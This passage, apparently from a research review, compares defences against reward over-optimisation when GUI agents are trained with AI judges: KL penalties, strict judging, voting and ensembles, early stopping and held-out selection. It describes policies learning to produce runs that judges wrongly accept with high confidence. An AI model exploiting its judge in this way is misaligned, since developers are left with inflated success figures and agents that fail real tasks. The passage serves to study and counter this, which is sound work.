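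There is little evidence on KL penalties for GUI agents trained with judges. Wan et al. and OpenWebRL both omit the penalty, and neither tests the effect of adding it. Clipping in GRPO doesn't replace the penalty, because small policy changes in the same direction can still accumulate across batches. Aouad et al.'s result suggests allowing a larger total policy change when the reward model has been trained on more data, but their formula gives no usable limit for a prompted judge, which may not have been trained on any comparisons.

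Stricter judging, which Li and colleagues favour, has more support than lenient judging. In ZeroGUI's experiments, false accepts hurt training more than false rejects. Yang and colleagues explain that a negative reward gives the policy less specific guidance than a positive one, so a mistaken negative reward does less harm.

Strictness still has limits as a defence against over-optimisation. CUAJudge passed fewer runs than the rules at the start of training but still had the largest gap in the experiment. Raising a judge's threshold removes false accepts made with low confidence, but a policy can still learn to produce runs that the judge wrongly accepts with high confidence. OS-Themis stayed strict throughout and had the smallest unconfirmed gain, but rule-checked success rose by only 5.0 points under it, compared with 16.0 under the rules.

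Voting over repeated samples, as in ZeroGUI, also raises judging costs. Four samples per run would raise OpenWebRL's GPT-4.1 costs from about $545 to $2,180. Another option is to combine different models. Aouad and colleagues cite work on language models in which such ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but GUI judges tend to fail on the same hard runs, so an ensemble of them may offer less protection.

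Early stopping assumes that the judge will eventually mislead the policy, and is meant to keep the version from before that happens. It needs a measure of success that doesn't come from the judge, since the judge's score may still be rising at that point. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, early stopping would have helped with CUAJudge and OS-Themis, because test success with both ended below its first measurement. For Chrome, each test took 69 attempts, about 7% of the 960 training attempts made since the previous test, although test attempts could last longer.

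The trainer also risks stopping during a temporary dip. In the rule-based run, test success was still rising at step 75, so stopping early would have lost real progress. Saving each version and choosing among them afterwards avoids this risk, but requires finishing the run. The tasks used to choose a version can't then give a fair estimate of its success rate, because the choice favours versions that did well on them by luck. Measuring the chosen agent requires a separate set of tasks that weren't used in training or selection.
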